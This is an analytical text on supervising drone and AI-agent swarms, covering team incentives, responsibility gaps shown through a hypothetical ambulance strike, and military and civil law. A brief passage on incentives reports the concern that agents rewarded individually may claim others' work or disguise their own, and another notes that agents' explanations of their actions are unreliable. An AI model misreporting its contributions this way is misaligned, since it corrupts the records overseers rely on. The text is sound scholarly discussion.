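Suppose a principal can see how many rooftops a swarm has searched but not how much each member contributed. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem for teams of people. In a simple version, each of n members chooses an effort eᵢ, which costs that member eᵢ²/2. The team's output is the sum of the efforts, and the members share it equally. Member i is left with

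(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2.

Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, but the member who made the effort receives only 1/n of it. The cost of additional effort rises in proportion to eᵢ, so the member stops at eᵢ = 1/n. The team as a whole would do best if the member continued until eᵢ = 1.

| Members | Effort each member chooses | Joint output | Output if everyone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
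| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Adding members does not increase the output, because each one reduces its effort by enough to cancel the gain. Changing the shares does not solve the problem either. Holmström showed that, in a team like this, no rule that always divides the whole output among the members can make the effort that is best for the team also the best choice for each member.

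A group penalty can solve it, because the members then sometimes receive less than they produced. Suppose every member receives 1 if the output reaches n, and nothing otherwise. If all the others choose an effort of 1, a member who does the same is left with 1 − ½ = ½. A member who does any less gets no reward, so the best choice is now an effort of 1. The principal can restore full effort without knowing what any individual did.

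The penalty has two weaknesses even in this simple version. If nobody else makes an effort, a single member cannot profitably reach the target alone, so everyone doing nothing is also stable. And whoever keeps the forfeited output profits when the team fails.

It can also be unfair, because all 100 members lose their reward if one does not work. They can also lose it through bad luck. Suppose each member works fully but has a 1% chance of losing its contribution through no fault of its own. The chance of at least one contribution being lost is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the principal would usually penalise a team in which everyone had worked. Working would also stop being worthwhile, since a 37% chance of receiving 1 does not cover a cost of ½. The principal would have to raise the stakes, which would make each undeserved penalty larger.

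Applying this model to software agents requires defining effort and reward. Effort might be the computing time an agent uses to check its work, and reward might be its score in training. The model may fit the agents' principals better, for example five companies that share a marketplace and each decide how much to spend on making their agents safe.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, uses the theory of incentives to work out how many agents a principal should put on a team, and what incentives to give them, when the agents are AIs that respond to rewards and penalties. Ray proves that the best number of agents depends on the environment but the best incentives do not, so a principal with a different project should change only the size of the team.

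The result still holds in Ray's model when the principal employs a supervisory AI agent to manage the team. If supervisors and workers both vary in quality, assigning the best supervisors to the best workers is efficient, although someone worried about mistakes might prefer to assign the best supervisors to the weakest workers. These results are mathematical, so their practical use depends on whether real agents respond to incentives as the model assumes.

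Someone must measure each agent's contribution before agents can be rewarded individually, which might seem fairer than a group penalty. Anderson warns that this training could encourage agents to take credit for others' work, or to disguise their own so that others cannot claim it. Either would damage the records that an investigator needs.

A principal who sees only joint results can also look for a faulty member by changing who works together. Suppose one of 1,000 members spoils the result of any group it belongs to. Testing 500 of them shows which half contains it, testing 250 from that half narrows the search further, and ten tests are enough to find it. If agents behave differently from run to run, each test would need repeating. The method can't identify a faulty member if the fault lies in the combination. In the earlier example of forty agents that overloaded a server, each half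 of twenty passes the test, so the investigator at least knows to stop looking for one bad agent.

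## Who is responsible for what a swarm decided?

Suppose an army sends sixty armed drones into a valley to destroy rocket launchers mounted on lorries. The supervisor's single order sets the area, the type of vehicle and a time limit of forty minutes. The drones divide the targets among themselves and destroy nine launchers. They also destroy an ambulance, killing the driver and a patient.

The drones kept good records, so investigators can work out what happened. Dust had covered the ambulance's markings. Three drones saw it from different sides, and each put the chance that it was a launcher at 70%. The software allows a strike only at 90% or more, so none of the three would have attacked alone. But the swarm pooled their reports as if they were independent. A chance of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and if the reports really were independent and the odds were even beforehand, the combined odds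 would be

(7/3)³ = 12.7 to 1, or a chance of 93%.

All three drones ran the same recognition software and made the same mistake about the ambulance's box-shaped body. Once the estimate passed 90%, the nearby drones bid for the strike. A fourth drone, which had never had the ambulance in view, won because it had the most battery left. The number of targets destroyed on the supervisor's display rose from six to seven.

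### The argument for a responsibility gap

A harm leaves a responsibility gap if it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from how people usually divide responsibility for machines. The user is responsible if a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns from experience fits neither case, because its user cannot predict it and its programmer did not write the behaviour that caused the harm.

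Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Applied to the ambulance, the combined argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. The supervisor did not choose the ambulance and never saw it.
3. The maker's engineers did not choose it either, and could not predict what the drones would do in that valley.
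4. The drones are machines, which cannot bear responsibility.

If nobody else had more control or knowledge, it follows that nobody is responsible for the two deaths.

Matthias and Sparrow disagree about how to respond to this gap in responsibility. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it must find some moral and legal way to deal with the gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear full responsibility.

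Both arguments concern single machines. Matthias traces the responsibility gap mainly to learning, but learning had not changed the software of the drones in the valley since they left the factory. The decision arose from their interaction, through three doubtful reports, a formula and an auction. A supervisor with one drone could have watched its camera feed, whereas this supervisor had only a count of targets. A swarm can therefore seem to produce a responsibility gap even if every member runs a fixed and fairly simple program.

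### How much does a person have to foresee?

Nobody could have predicted that the drones would attack this particular ambulance, but Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that responsibility does not require such a precise prediction. An oil executive whose company rewards a drilling team for finishing quickly should know that the team is likely to skip safety checks, even without knowing which ones.

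Suppose tests had shown that the swarm wrongly attacks one in every 500 other vehicles it examines, and 200 such vehicles use the valley's road during the mission. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ = 33%.

A supervisor who knew these figures would know that she was taking a one-in-three risk of attacking somebody she had no right to attack, even though she could not tell which vehicle was in danger.

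Matthias argues that statistical knowledge of this kind does not settle who is responsible, because a good average does not rule out an error. This is a fair point about who caused a particular error, but it is less convincing about whether somebody was entitled to take the risk. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child might step into the road, but still deserves blame for the danger.

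The first premise is therefore too strict if it requires people to foresee the exact harm. It still rules out blaming them for a kind of failure that nobody could have expected. The ambulance failure was probably foreseeable in kind, because engineers know that copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so they had reason to doubt a formula that treated three copies as independent sources. But if they had tested the drones only one at a time, the error would not have appeared in the test results, and the supervisor would have had too low an estimate of the risk.

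### Responsibility for sending the swarm

The supervisor did launch the drones, and somebody chose the area, the time and the rules for a strike. Sparrow says that armed forces prefer to hold the officer who ordered the weapon's use responsible, and compares this to long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if they do.

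Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer would bear the blame for decisions that somebody or something else made. This objection grows stronger as weapons become more autonomous, but the comparison is still fairly close for drones with a fixed program and a measured error rate. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, similarly concludes that in many situations weapons can lawfully carry out targeting tasks without direct human input, if people decide when and how to use them and follow a targeting process like NATO's.

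Merel Ekelhof, a co-author of the UNIDIR study, argues that the person who fires a weapon often has little control even today. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night without ever seeing it. Other people have identified the compound, checked that an attack would be lawful and estimated the danger to civilians. The pilot flies to the right area and presses a switch when the computer suggests it, and a satellite signal guides the bomb.

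*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws partly on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe the wider targeting process. In NATO, political representatives set the objectives and approve broad sets of targets before the military process begins. A commander turns the objectives into tasks, and staff then develop a list of targets and match weapons to them. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across many people, so it makes little sense to look for all of it in the person at the controls.

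This weakens the second premise, since people may have had control even though the supervisor did not see the ambulance. But somebody had examined the specific compound before the F-16 pilot took off, whereas in the valley people had approved a type of vehicle and an area, and nobody had examined the vehicle that the drones destroyed. Spreading control across an organisation can make up for what the supervisor does not see only if someone else sees it.

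Some people therefore demand human control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with bringing this demand to the centre of the debate. Whether a swarm meets it depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole mission is one attack, the supervisor's order may be enough. If each vehicle counts as a separate attack, there were ten attacks in the valley and nobody controlled any of them individually.

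Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* objects that requiring an operator to authorise an attack may give up one of the benefits of autonomy, since people can be slower than machines. Here, speed was a poor excuse for skipping authorisation, because with ten targets in forty minutes the supervisor would have had an average of four minutes for each. It would be a better one with hundreds of targets.

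Requiring the supervisor to approve the attack might not have saved the ambulance either. Sparrow points out that people who approve an attack often rely on a machine's description of the target. If the display had shown an icon labelled "launcher, 93%", the supervisor might well have agreed, misled by the same error in the formula that affected the drones.

### Many hands

The second and third premises cover only the supervisor and the maker's engineers, but many other people helped to put the drones in the valley. Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a decision to which many contributed. The table lists some plausible contributions to the ambulance strike.

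| Person | Contribution | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Wrote the formula that pools reports | Ignored errors that the drones share |
| Test manager | Approved the drones | Tested them only one at a time |
| Buyer for the army | Chose this swarm | Did not ask how it behaves as a group |
| Mission planner | Chose the valley | Overlooked a road that ambulances use |
| Commander | Approved the mission | Allowed strikes without human approval |
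| Supervisor | Launched the swarm | Did not question its limits |

Each of them could object that somebody else would have done the same. Thompson rejects this excuse because if it worked for one person, it would work for everyone, and nobody would be responsible. If the launch needed approval from only one of two officers and both gave it, neither approval would make a difference, since the other would be enough. Thompson would still count each approval as a cause, because it would have been necessary if the other had been absent.

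To decide whether someone who caused an outcome is to blame for it, Thompson also asks whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, so the engineer who never considered shared errors may deserve more blame than the supervisor who trusted the published threshold of 90%. The third premise fails if the engineers could have found the problem with reasonable care.

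But blaming each person for their own lapse may not account for the whole harm. Six people who each made a modest mistake are not killers, even though two people died. Thompson admits that the damage an organisation does can exceed everything its members are individually to blame for.

Thompson proposes making particular people responsible in advance for how the organisation works. They need enough knowledge to notice a dangerous pattern and enough independence to report it. These requirements can conflict, because the people with the most knowledge often have friends inside the organisation. Someone should likewise be responsible for the rules a swarm's members use to pool information and divide up targets. Otherwise, one team may check the individual drones and another may train the supervisors, while nobody checks how the drones interact.

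### Blame that falls on the supervisor

After an accident, the public may assign blame before everyone involved has been investigated. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while the operator takes the blame.

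Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

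The supervisor of the drones is in a similar position. The organisation gave her the authority to stop the swarm and a button to do it, but not the information she needed to use it in time. Her display showed only how many targets the drones had destroyed, so she could not see from it that one of the vehicles was an ambulance. People may still assume that she could have prevented the strike because she had the button.

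The same can happen to people who supervise software agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that guidelines and warnings leave users almost entirely responsible for checking what AI agents do, with almost no tools to do it well. Telling the supervisor of an agent swarm to "review all outputs" could put the blame on her without giving her any real control.

Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent or always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. The operators could not see the error, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry. Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents and mostly concerns American news coverage, so it does not show how often operators take unfair blame. But it gives investigators a reason to ask, before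 judging a supervisor, what she could actually see and do.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is meant to prevent such mismatches between responsibility and control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Getting the right result by luck is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background of the picture, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

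The people who ordered the mission had a decisive reason not to attack an ambulance. One test of tracking is whether the swarm holds its fire when a vehicle that looks somewhat like a launcher is actually an ambulance. In the valley, the swarm did not hold its fire. That one mistake does not prove that the swarm fails the tracking condition, which requires only reasonable reliability. To measure reliability, testers would have to present the swarm with ambulances in dust, in darkness and from several angles.

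They would also have to test the whole swarm. Each drone that saw the ambulance was uncertain enough to hold its fire, as a careful person would want, but the pooled estimate removed that caution. A swarm can therefore fail the tracking condition even when each drone meets it, which is another case of non-composition.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

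Suppose the engineer knew that the formula could overstate the swarm's confidence but assumed that the army would take responsibility for its use. Suppose also that the supervisor accepted that responsibility but believed that a 93% estimate was right 93% of the time. The swarm then fails the tracing condition, because neither person both understood the machine and accepted responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same division between programmers and commanders, and say that it arguably creates a responsibility gap.

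However, when tracing fails, that does not always excuse everyone. The person who decided to give the supervisor a swarm without teaching her how it weighs evidence may be at fault, even if they did not understand the formula either.

Both conditions are compatible with swarm-level supervision, because neither requires the supervisor to follow every drone. The army could meet the tracing condition by training her to recognize which situations the swarm handles badly. It could make tracking easier by simplifying the surroundings, as a city might give self-driving cars a separate lane, for example by limiting strikes to areas without civilian traffic. Meeting the two conditions would still take a good deal of work before launch.

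Meeting the conditions for meaningful control would not make the mission right. A commander who knew that the swarm could not recognise ambulances, and sent it anyway because she did not care, might still have meaningful control over it, and she would then clearly be to blame.

### What a commander should have known

Most commanders would be less callous, but it is harder to say how much they have to find out. The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders answerable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control. Broadly, it applies if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

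The doctrine of command responsibility does not directly apply to a swarm, because a drone cannot commit a crime. It could apply to the supervisor's own superior if the supervisor had acted criminally, but she may only have trusted her equipment. Extending the doctrine to drones would require treating them as subordinates by analogy or changing the law.

Even as an analogy, command responsibility raises a problem about knowledge. A commander who sees only the number of targets destroyed does not know that one of them was an ambulance. If actual knowledge were necessary, she could reduce her responsibility by choosing a display that showed her less. The "should have known" standard limits this by making her answerable for failing to look when a reasonable commander would have looked.

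What a reasonable commander would do also changes with time. Before the mission, she might have relied on the maker's tests. Once she learns about the ambulance, she knows that the swarm can make this mistake, and she cannot plead ignorance if she sends it out the next day with the same formula on a road that ambulances use. An army that never inspects the wreckage after a strike might not learn of the mistake at all, so a commander also needs some way to discover mistakes that the swarm counts as successes.

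### Could the swarm itself be responsible?

The remaining premise is that the drones cannot bear responsibility. Sparrow argues that holding something responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. An army could dismantle the drone that hit the ambulance, but there is no reason to think the drone would suffer. Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*.

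Dismantling that drone would also be misguided, since it had only gone where the others sent it. Perhaps the swarm as a whole made the decision. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups, such as companies, are agents in their own right. A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds, as in the life raft vote in the previous section. List and Pettit consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and can control which one it chooses.

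The swarm faced a significant choice and had some control over it, but it could not judge the options in List and Pettit's sense. The drones compared probabilities with a threshold, and nothing in their program represented why an ambulance matters. An agent swarm comes closer, because its members can read rules and write out moral arguments. Whether they understand those arguments is disputed, and their explanations of their actions are not always reliable.

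Companies can also answer for what they do. Their officers can explain a decision, apologise and change a policy, and the company has money to pay. Thompson notes that courts can fine an organisation whether or not it counts as a moral agent. A swarm owns nothing, so the army would have to pay any fine, as well as the cost of scrapping the drones. If the army used the same software in another sixty drones the following week, it is not clear whether that would be the same swarm.

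The army is therefore a better candidate for group responsibility than the swarm, because it chose the equipment, set the procedures and can change both. But holding any group responsible may burden members who did nothing to cause the harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* points out. This is a serious objection to blaming every soldier for the ambulance, but a weaker one to making the army pay compensation, because payment does not imply that each soldier was at fault.

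### Blame, liability and explanation

Part of the disagreement about responsibility gaps comes from using "responsibility" to mean blame, liability or a duty to explain. Blame is a judgement that somebody acted wrongly. Liability is an obligation to pay for harm or accept another legal consequence. A duty to explain is an obligation to tell the people affected what happened and why. These have different requirements, so supervising a swarm only as a group affects them differently.

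| | What it requires | For the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | A person's fault, judged by what they could know and control | Possible for the launch, the limits or the design, but not for choosing the ambulance |
| Strict liability | A link between the harm and the organisation that used the swarm | Falls on the army, whichever drone or person went wrong |
| Duty to explain | Adequate records and somebody with the authority to answer | Falls on the army, which must have kept the records |

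Blame is the hardest to preserve. If the engineers, planners and commander all took reasonable care and the swarm fails in a new way, nobody deserves blame. Matthias gives an example that doesn't involve a swarm, in which a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long delay in its radio signals. People treat this as an accident, and society bears the loss.

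Sparrow accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is responsible, but denies that an army may use a weapon that typically causes them. If a swarm kept causing deaths that careful people could neither foresee nor prevent, it would become less and less convincing to call each one an accident. At some point, the commander would deserve blame for continuing to use the swarm.

Strict liability means liability without proof of fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that it requires only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If the law allowed the families to claim, they would have to show only whose swarm it was, not which drone misjudged the ambulance or which engineer should have known better. Even that can be difficult if nobody recorded on whose behalf the drones were acting.

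Requiring the army to pay for wrongful strikes can also give it a reason to be careful. Suppose it must pay $2 million after any mission with a wrongful strike, and closing the road first would cost $50,000 and reduce the chance of such a strike from 33% to 5%. Closing the road would lower the expected payment by 0.28 × $2 million = $560,000, far more than it would cost. But this works only if the payment is large enough to matter to the army, and a rich army might treat it as an operating cost. The families may also feel that receiving money does not settle who was responsible.

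Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. In the ambulance case, the army can explain why it sent the swarm, why it chose those limits and how three drones counted the same mistake three times. It cannot give anybody's reason for choosing the ambulance, because nobody had one. An honest explanation has to include this fact, even though relatives may find it harder to accept than a story about one careless operator.

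The account should still name the people who made the decisions that mattered. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding judgements about individuals, because an account without them is a poor guide for later officials. In the ambulance case, blaming "the system" would leave the next engineer and commander unsure what to do differently. The supervisor saw only the group and may be unable to provide this account, so the army has to decide before the launch who will.

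## What do laws and official rules require of a swarm's supervisors?

Most of the rules that apply to swarms were written for single machines. Some require attention to every machine, some to every decision, and others only to the system as a whole. They also place the duty on different people, such as the pilot, the commander, the manufacturer or the company that runs the machines. A supervisor who cannot follow each machine can still comply with a rule about the whole system, but can usually comply with a rule about each decision only by judging the possible decisions in advance.

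### What counts as one attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, mostly regulates "attacks". Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only fighters and military objects. Under the principle of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The people who plan or decide on an attack must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is.

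The legal duties of a swarm's supervisor depend heavily on whether "an attack" means one strike or the whole mission. In the valley described in the previous section, sixty drones destroyed nine launchers and an ambulance after a single order. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon strikes it several times at once. But it dates the start of each attack to when a person activates the weapon. On this view, there were ten attacks in the valley, and all ten began with the supervisor's order.

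The reasoning is that people must make the legal judgements, and activation is the last point at which a person has to act. The ICRC also points to a treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine.

The supervisor must therefore judge, before launch, every strike the swarm might make in its area during the mission, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. She does not have to watch each drone, but she must restrict the mission enough that she can tell what the drones could hit. She could hardly have done that in the valley, where 200 other vehicles used the road.

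The ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently. Some states also insist on judging the military advantage from the attack "as a whole". Suppose planners expect a strike on one launcher beside a clinic to kill six civilians, and strikes on eight other launchers to kill none. Six deaths may well be excessive for destroying one launcher but may seem acceptable for destroying nine. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher can justify, so whether the deaths are found excessive can depend on whether the strikes are judged separately or together.

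There is a good military argument for judging a mission as a whole. The first twenty drones may destroy nothing because their job is to draw anti-aircraft fire so that the next five can get through, and those twenty flights have no value if judged alone. But judging the whole mission also lets its success outweigh one indefensible strike, much as an average can hide ten drones flying the wrong way.

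Even states that favour judging an attack as a whole, rather than strike by strike, face limits. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits bombarding a town by treating several clearly separate military targets in it as one. The rule of distinction also still applies, so an ambulance is not a lawful target even if the same attack destroys nine launchers.

The duty to take precautions continues after launch. Under the same protocol, those in charge must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". In the valley, however, no person learned that the drones' identification of the ambulance was uncertain. The planners therefore have to decide before launch which uncertain identifications the drones must report, and leave enough time for somebody to act on the reports.

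### When no supervisor may use the swarm

A weapon is unlawful, however carefully people supervise it, if they cannot direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. According to the ICRC paper, people can give only probabilities for how a complex swarm with emergent behaviour will perform under the conditions they expect. The paper concludes that a commander could hardly anticipate the effects of such a swarm, and that one based on machine learning would "likely be indiscriminate by nature".

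This is the ICRC's opinion, and its objection cannot rest on uncertainty alone, since artillery fire is uncertain too. But gunners have measured how far their shells scatter under similar conditions, while a swarm's behaviour can change with its surroundings and, as in the flocking simulations, with its size. An army can therefore answer the ICRC much better if it has tested the whole swarm, at full size and in realistic conditions, than if it has tested its drones one at a time.

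Verbruggen points out that international law requires states to conduct a legal review of new weapons while they are still under study or development. For a swarm, this review would have to cover the rules for pooling information and dividing targets, since those rules caused the error in the valley.

The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A lorry that soldiers have borrowed becomes civilian again once they return it, but a weapon that recognises the lorry by its shape cannot detect the change. Drones in the Swarm Forge trial proposed attacking white pickup trucks, which illustrates the danger.

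The paper also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target, but may look like one to a sensor. A swarm that struck everyone who matched its description of a soldier might leave no survivors, which could breach the separate rule against denying quarter. Neither the ban nor the limit to military objects is yet a specific rule of law.

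### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every target. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that judgement over the use of force differs from control over the weapon. Such judgement includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and a supervisor can make these decisions for a whole swarm.

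Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator. The controls must give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

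Weapons that the directive classes as semi-autonomous do not need this senior review. They engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Three launchers that the supervisor has seen on a screen would fit this description well. "Any launcher in the valley" is closer to a category than to a selected group, although the wording leaves room for argument.

The directive also does not specify whose judgement matters most. Verbruggen compares two American missile systems. Commanders who use the Aegis naval system write a doctrine for each new mission, setting limits on what the system may do, while operators of the Patriot system choose between modes that somebody else has programmed. Some analysts therefore say that Aegis reflects the commander's intent and Patriot that of its designers and testers. A supervisor who can only pick a stored behaviour for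 a swarm is in the Patriot operator's position, because the people who developed that behaviour have already exercised much of the judgement.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that regulates weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told an expert group to agree on elements of a possible new instrument. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

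*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts used the phrase "integrated combination". The campaign organisation Article 36 (2025) had objected that this could imply a single physical unit, although the functions of such a weapon may be dispersed.

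The new wording suits the attack in the valley, where three drones identified the target and a fourth destroyed it. But EJIL: Talk! points out that the machines in the system can change from moment to moment, so people may not be able to list them beforehand. An unarmed camera drone might count as part of a weapon merely because it can pass a target to an armed one, and might then need its own legal review.

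A swarm can still fall within the definition when its supervisor names a type of target. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a system qualifies if it selects which objects within a given class to engage. A swarm ordered to destroy rocket launchers would therefore qualify if it selected which ones to attack.

The July draft of the report also set out what people would have to do. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises its main provisions:

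- Armed forces could not use such weapons if they could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires.
- People would have to exercise judgement and control, with specific measures to put this into practice.
- Tests would have to include realistic and variable conditions.
- The weapons would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Most of these provisions concern the weapon as a system, so they would not oblige anyone to watch each drone. The traceability requirement would matter a great deal for swarms, because decisions the drones make jointly can be hard to reconstruct.

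The wording changed before adoption. At the September session, states considered replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the new text made clear that people exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states had already accepted the group's work as such a basis.

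The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by 2:00 on the last night, a proposal to negotiate a protocol had become one to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed.

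On 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will keep drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). As of December 2026, the talks have therefore placed no new legal duty on anyone who supervises an armed swarm.

Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback. Russia, the United States and some other states argue that existing law is enough, while supporters of new rules want to close gaps in accountability, according to a Reuters report from March carried by ThePrint. The ICRC's position paper partly supports the opponents of new rules, since it derives strict limits on swarms from existing law. But it also shows why supporters are dissatisfied with that law. Two commanders can read the same law and disagree about whether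 they are launching one attack or ten, and the ICRC's proposed limits on targets would give them a clearer instruction.

### Civil drones

Under Part 107, the American rules for small civil drones, a pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, with limited exceptions, and nobody may fly "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time". The one-aircraft limit requires attention to each machine, and a light show with 500 drones is legal only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives it.

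The FAA grants a waiver if the applicant shows that the operation can be safe under the waiver's conditions. Oversight then applies to the show as a whole, but individuals are still largely responsible. The pilot in command remains directly responsible for the flight, and the waiver names a person who is responsible for its safe conduct. A rule focused on the pilot can clarify who should have checked the settings, but it does not by itself ensure that the company has given that person enough help. In Orlando, the pilot had no formal second check.

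In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would shift the main responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety of the company's flights, and flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the aircraft would largely fly themselves.

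Under the FAA's 2025 proposal, a delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, while a larger or riskier operation would need a certificate and face closer FAA scrutiny. The FAA can change these figures and the division of duties in a final rule.

Part 108 would suit swarm-level supervision better than Part 107, because it would make the company responsible for staffing, training and procedures that no pilot can arrange alone. Its main risk is that nobody will be able to attend to a single aircraft. If the operations supervisor is responsible for the whole fleet and each coordinator watches a screen full of aircraft, the company has to make sure that somebody still has the time and authority to stop a particular drone.

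European Union Regulation 2019/947 already combines the two approaches. Light shows generally belong to its "specific" category, for which the operator, usually a company, must assess the risks and obtain an authorisation. The operator must also designate a competent pilot for each flight. If the flight is autonomous, meaning a pilot cannot intervene, the operator must instead assign the pilot's responsibilities and tasks to other people for every phase of the flight.

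### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act matters mainly for civil drones and agent swarms, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system safely.

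A person must therefore be able to override any output but need not review every one. The Act is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This shows that the legislators knew how to require attention to each decision and chose not to for most systems.

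The Act places these duties on organisations. The provider must build the means of oversight into the system or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, what to arrange. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems must also record relevant events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act does not require a record of every message between agents, although investigators may need one to reconstruct what a swarm did.

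None of these duties applies yet. The EU delayed them in June 2026 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Many agent swarms will fall outside these rules even then. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that "agent" is not a legal category in the Act, so the rules depend on what an agent is used for. Agents that screen job applicants are high-risk, but agents that write code generally are not. The swarm of 300 agents that modernises a company's accounting system would probably fall outside Article 14, however hard it is to supervise.

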